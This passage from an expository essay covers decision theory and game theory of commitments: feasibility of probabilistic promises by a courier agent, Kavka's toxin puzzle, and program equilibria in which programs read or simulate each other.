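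One solution is to let the agent change its plans only in advance. If it must cancel tomorrow's task today, it will keep a task that costs 3, which is worth 0.5 to it today, and cancel one that costs 9, which is worth −2.5. These are the exceptions it would have chosen beforehand, and nobody has to check its reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retirement plan of this kind, which takes money from a worker's pay and requires a month's notice to leave. For the same reason, Strotz would trust people to decide how much to save starting a couple of years from now. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules should take effect only after two years. The delay works only if the agent learns what it needs to know early enough. It doesn't help someone who wakes up ill on the day of the task. Kydland and Prescott would allow faster changes in emergencies,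 but somebody still has to decide what counts as an emergency.

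## When a commitment is feasible

A commitment is feasible if at least one policy available to the agent satisfies it. Deposits, rules and notice periods can give an agent a reason to keep a commitment, but they don't help if the commitment is infeasible. Which policies are available depends on the agent's surroundings, memory, computing power and other promises. The agent may also be wrong about its surroundings, and there may be some commitments it cannot sincerely form.

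### The highest probability the agent can promise

The provider can calculate the highest probability of success it can promise. For this calculation, it replaces its own rewards with a reward of 1 for being in Φ at time T and 0 for everything else. A policy's value is then its probability of success, and Bellman's method finds the highest value. For the courier, the value is 1 at B, where it can deliver, and 0 at C, so the value at the start is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The courier can therefore promise any probability of delivery up to 0.9.

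The courier's pay does not affect this limit. If its own work paid 900 instead of 9, the courier would give up far more by keeping a promise to deliver with probability 0.8, but the promise would still be feasible. A later deadline could raise the limit. If the courier had one more step and could get from C to B with probability 0.5, it could promise delivery by time 3 with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

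This calculation has no constraints, so some deterministic policy always reaches the maximum. A courier that cannot randomize can therefore promise a single client as much as one that can, but it gives up more of its own work to keep a promise below the maximum. An imprecise source of random numbers has a similar effect. If the courier decides by tossing four coins, it can set q only to multiples of 1/16. To keep a promise of 0.8, it must round q up from 8/9 to 15/16, which lowers its expected reward from 1.8 to about 1.4.

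### What the agent can compute and carry out

A policy may exist that the agent cannot follow. Suppose the client is equally likely to live in either of two streets near B, and the courier has time to try only one. On the way to B, the courier passes a sign that shows the right street. A courier that remembers the sign can deliver with probability 0.9. A courier whose choice at B depends only on being at B cannot use the sign, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.45. A promise to deliver with probability at least 0.8 is therefore feasible only for the first courier, unless the modeller adds the sign to the state.

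Zhang and colleagues note that a commitment may be infeasible with a short lookahead, where the agent stops updating its beliefs early, but feasible with a longer one. This can happen only when the agent is uncertain about the transition probabilities, because if it knows them, some memoryless policy already achieves the highest probability of success.

Looking for a policy without lookahead is still a useful first test, since finding one shows that the commitment is feasible. A failed search doesn't rule the commitment out, because it may require a policy with lookahead or the software may have missed a policy that exists. When transitions are uncertain, some solvers must start from a policy that satisfies the commitment, and finding one may be as hard as deciding whether the commitment is feasible. A cautious provider therefore promises a success probability no higher than that of a policy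 it has found.

### Several commitments together

Two commitments can each be feasible alone but infeasible together. Suppose an agent can choose whether to be at a place D at noon. It can promise to be there with probability 0.6, or to be somewhere else with probability 0.6. It cannot promise both, because the two outcomes cannot both happen and their probabilities would add up to 1.2.

The provider has to put all its commitments into one linear program and check whether it has a solution, because commitments that are feasible in pairs may not be feasible together. Suppose the courier can serve only one client per trip and three clients each ask for a 0.4 probability of being served. Any two of these commitments add up to 0.8, which is below the courier's limit of 0.9, but all three add up to 1.2.

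Whether several commitments are feasible together can also depend on whether the agent can randomize. The courier that promised 0.5 to one client and 0.3 to another could keep both promises only by dividing its visits to B between them. If it had to do the same thing on every visit, it would give one client 0.9 and the other nothing.

An agent that takes on a new commitment midway must check it against what it still owes. Suppose the courier has promised one client delivery with probability 0.8, and on reaching B must deliver with probability 8/9 to keep that promise. If a second client asks for a delivery there, the courier can promise a probability of at most 1/9, even though it could serve that client with certainty if it had no earlier commitment.

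### The model and the world

All these calculations use the provider's own model, which may be wrong. Suppose the courier believes that the road leads to B with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.75. By its own calculation, it can keep a promise to deliver with probability 0.8 by delivering on eight of every nine visits to B. The client's real chance of delivery is 0.75 × 8/9, or about 0.67. Even if the courier always delivered from B, that chance would be only 0.75, so the promise was not actually feasible.

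The commitment that Zhang and colleagues defined in 2017 protects the recipient from part of this risk, because it must hold in every process on the provider's list. The courier that was unsure about the bridge could therefore promise only 0.7. The definition gives no protection if the true process is missing from the list, for example because a flood has washed away the road on the far side.

The provider can also leave a margin for error. If the courier has reached B on 90 of its last 100 trips, the estimated probability is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03, so the true probability could easily be as low as 0.84. A promise of 0.8 is therefore fairly safe, whereas a promise of 0.9 has about an even chance of being infeasible.

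Errors are harder to notice when an agent underestimates what it can commit to. A courier that thinks the road is worse than it is will refuse promises it could have kept, and the client will buy a substitute without learning that it could have relied on the courier.

### The toxin puzzle

Some philosophers think that an agent can be unable to form a commitment that it could easily carry out. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire's offer involving a toxin that makes anyone who drinks it painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention. They don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

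Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so they might arrange to have no choice. They could hire a killer to shoot them if they don't drink, or sign away their money to a political party they dislike. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. They simply have to intend to drink. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that they cannot:

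1. Whether they have won the money does not depend on what they do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So tomorrow afternoon they will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. They will have a substantial reason not to drink it, which is the pain.
4. They know all this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. Therefore they cannot form the intention tonight.
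7. Therefore they cannot win the money.

The story guarantees the first, third and fourth steps. The dispute is over the fifth step and whether the second follows from the first.

Kavka supports the fifth step with an account of what intentions are. If they were orders that people give themselves, anyone could win by watching the clock and giving the order at midnight. Kavka thinks they are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the action rather than reasons for having the intention. The million dollars gives the person a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. Similarly, nobody can come to believe that it is raining just because someone offers to pay them for believing it. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning doesn't help, since a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

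Defenders of resolute choice deny that the second step follows from the first. Gauthier compares whole courses of action. Someone who forms the intention and then drinks ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. Forming the intention and not drinking would be better still, but nobody can choose that as a plan. So in the afternoon the person does have a reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best course they could have chosen. If drinking is rational, they can intend it the night before.

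Gauthier makes this less strange by imagining someone who spends the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer that will release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof that the person intends to drink, the million dollars would be well worth an unpleasant night. Gauthier argues that simply deciding to drink must then be rational too, since it brings the same money without the night on the couch.

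The comparison shows that it is worth being bound, which Kavka would accept. It doesn't settle what to do in the afternoon, because someone who has merely decided still has a choice, unlike the person on the couch. Levy similarly objects that the money is a reason to form the intention, but drinking brings no money, so drinking isn't rational just because the intention was. Levy also considers whether the intention might be a promise to oneself, and replies that breaking it would harm nobody, since the earlier self already has what it wanted. At most, Levy argues, it may be rational to turn oneself into someone who will act irrationally.

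Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, points out that philosophers disagree about exactly which limits on intention the toxin puzzle reveals, and whether these are metaphysical or rational. The difference matters for feasibility because a metaphysical limit would make a person unable to form the commitment, while a rational one would only make it a mistake to do so.

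The courier faces the same puzzle if a client pays in advance for a sincere intention to deliver and will never hire it again. On Kavka's account, a courier that knows it will prefer its own work at B can say that it will deliver but cannot intend to. A penalty for failing would give it a reason to deliver, and then it could form the intention. If the courier is instead a machine whose designer has stored the instruction "deliver at B", it will follow the instruction regardless of the reasons at B, much as people could if intentions were orders to themselves. A client that can read the instruction can therefore rely on the machine to deliver.

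### Commitments that depend on each other

The client might want a stored instruction of its own, such as "pay if and only if the courier delivers". If the courier's instruction is "deliver if and only if the client pays", both instructions are satisfied if the exchange takes place, and also if neither party acts. The two commitments are compatible but do not determine what will happen.

Other pairs of commitments contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each shop could keep its promise if the other's price were fixed, but they cannot both do so, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, shops that kept lowering their prices to comply would never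 finish. Both kinds of failure can occur in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's action, they may both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

These commitments fail because each depends on the other player's action, which in turn depends on that commitment. Making each commitment depend on the other commitment instead solves this, because both commitments are already fixed when the players act. In the version by Kalai and colleagues, each shop's advertisement contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and each has a rule to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both charge $450.

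### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this idea to computer programs. Each player submits a program that chooses the player's action. A program is text as well as instructions, so one program can read another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

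With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The outcome is always well defined because the programs compare texts instead of predicting each other's actions. Tennenholtz also excludes loops from the programming language, so every program reaches a decision.

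The method works in any finite game. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it plays its best response. The players all submit the same program, which lists a strategy for each player and a punishment for each player whose program differs. The punishment holds that player to its threat point. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria yield exactly the payoffs that players can reach by choosing their strategies independently and that give each player at least its threat point.

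Kalai and colleagues allow commitment devices of any kind, including advertisements, contracts and lawyers. A device space consists of the devices available to each player and a rule that sets each player's action for every pair of devices. Players may also act for themselves without a device. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one.

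For any finite game between two players, Kalai and colleagues construct a single device space whose equilibria include more payoffs than Tennenholtz's. The players can also reach payoffs that require them to coordinate their random choices. Consider a game in which each player can fight or give way:

- If both fight, each gets 2.
- If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0.
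- If both give way, both get 0.

Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so without commitments both fight and each gets 2. They would do best by taking turns at winning, which would average 5 each, but they play only once. If they randomize independently, as in Tennenholtz's result, their highest equal expected payoff is 3.125 each, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8.

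In the construction by Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are the same, the device adds the two numbers, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and uses the result to choose an outcome. For example, the first player could win if the result is below 0.5, and the second player otherwise. As long as one player's number is truly random, the result is too, and the other player cannot influence it. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions, which in this game means both fight. Each player therefore expects 5 from naming the agreed plan and at most 2 from naming another.

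Both results show what is possible, but not which equilibrium the players will choose. The players have to name the same plan or submit the same program, and there are usually many to choose from. Kalai and colleagues expect the players to talk first, as people do before signing a contract. Kalai and colleagues leave open what happens when a device only limits a player to a subset of its strategies and the player chooses from that subset later, which is how the courier's committed set works.

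### Programs that simulate each other

If two programs each cooperate only when the other's text matches their own, a difference in spacing is enough to make them defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, look for programs that respond to what other programs do instead of how they are written. Some earlier researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, but such proofs may be impossible when the other program is, say, a large neural network. Running the other program to see what it does is more practical.

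If each program simulates the other, the simulations could continue forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs interact, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the process ends. If ε is 0.1, there are nine levels of simulation on average.

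In the prisoner's dilemma above, this makes cooperation an equilibrium. If a player submits a program that cooperates with probability p, its opponent cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Each player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so raising p from 0 to 1 changes the player's expected payoff by 3(1 − ε) − 1. This change is positive whenever ε is below 2/3, which makes full cooperation the player's best choice.

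With three players, the method may never finish. A program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting the programs share a sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, as if they were at earlier rounds of a repeated game, and responds to what they did. The process ends because every simulation uses a shorter sequence.

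With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any payoffs that coordinated players could, as long as everyone gets strictly more than their threat point. Without shared random numbers, some equilibria disappear. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one pirate defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if both of the others hire a lawyer, all three get 9. If the other two could always detect a defection, nobody would defect.

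But one pirate can submit a program that defects when a certain random number is below 3/4, and can choose a number that stays the same in all of another program's simulations. For each of the other two programs, there is then a 3/4 chance that every simulation shows defection and a 1/4 chance that none does. The two programs draw their own random numbers, so their results are independent of each other and of whether the pirate really defects. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the pirate's expected payoff is 10.75. If they responded by defecting instead, the pirate would still expect about 10.66, so the pirate gains by cheating in either case.

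Cooper and colleagues prove that in some games, simulating programs cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs without shared random numbers. If each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, the programs can reach all of those payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. Which payoffs they can reach in other games is still open.

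### Feasible and credible

A player that submits a program must keep its commitment, because the computer runs the program. The courier has a choice at B, so its promise may be feasible without being credible. The courier may also have good reason to keep a promise it cannot keep. In the table, "paid" means that a third party holds the client's money and gives the courier 10 for each parcel it delivers.

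| | Credible | Not credible |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible** | Promises 0.9 and is paid. It delivers whenever it reaches B, and the client's chance is 0.9. | Promises 0.9 with nothing at stake. It does its own work at B, and the client's chance is 0. |
| **Infeasible** | Promises 0.95 and is paid. It delivers whenever it reaches B, but the client's chance is only 0.9. | Promises 0.95 with nothing at stake. It does its own work at B, and the client's chance is 0. |

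A courier that discovers midway that its promise was never feasible is in a different position from one that kept its promise but had the bad luck to end up at C. Suppose the courier promised a 0.8 chance of delivery because an old map put the chance of reaching B at 0.95, and it planned to deliver on 16 of every 19 visits to B. When it reaches B, it learns that the true chance of getting there was only 0.7. No policy could have given the client a 0.8 chance of delivery, so the committed set was empty from the start and the courier has no policy in it to choose.

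When a promise is impossible to keep, the rule that best protects the client is to come as close to it as possible. The courier then delivers every time it reaches B, which gives the client a 0.7 chance of delivery, and it gains nothing by promising too much. If an impossible promise instead required nothing, the courier could benefit from exaggerating. On the usual road, a courier that promised 0.9 would have to deliver whenever it reached B and would expect to earn 0.9, while one that promised 0.95 would be free to do its own work and earn 9. The residual requirement would also allow the courier to continue with its old plan, but the client's chance would then be only 0.7 × 16/19, or about 0.59.

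The courier should also tell the client the chance of delivery as soon as it finds out, if the client can still act on the news. The client values the parcel at 15 and a substitute at 3, so it should wait only if the chance of delivery is above 0.2. At 0.7, it would wait. If the courier learned on setting out that the chance was 0.1, waiting would be worth only 1.5, and the client could buy the substitute and release the courier to do its own work.

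When an agent can't keep all of its promises together, there is more than one way to come as close as possible to keeping them. Suppose the courier has promised one client 0.5 and another 0.6 but can serve only one of them per trip. The promises total 1.1, which exceeds its limit of 0.9 by 0.2. They don't determine how to divide this shortfall between the clients, so the courier has to consider which client can more easily do without the parcel.
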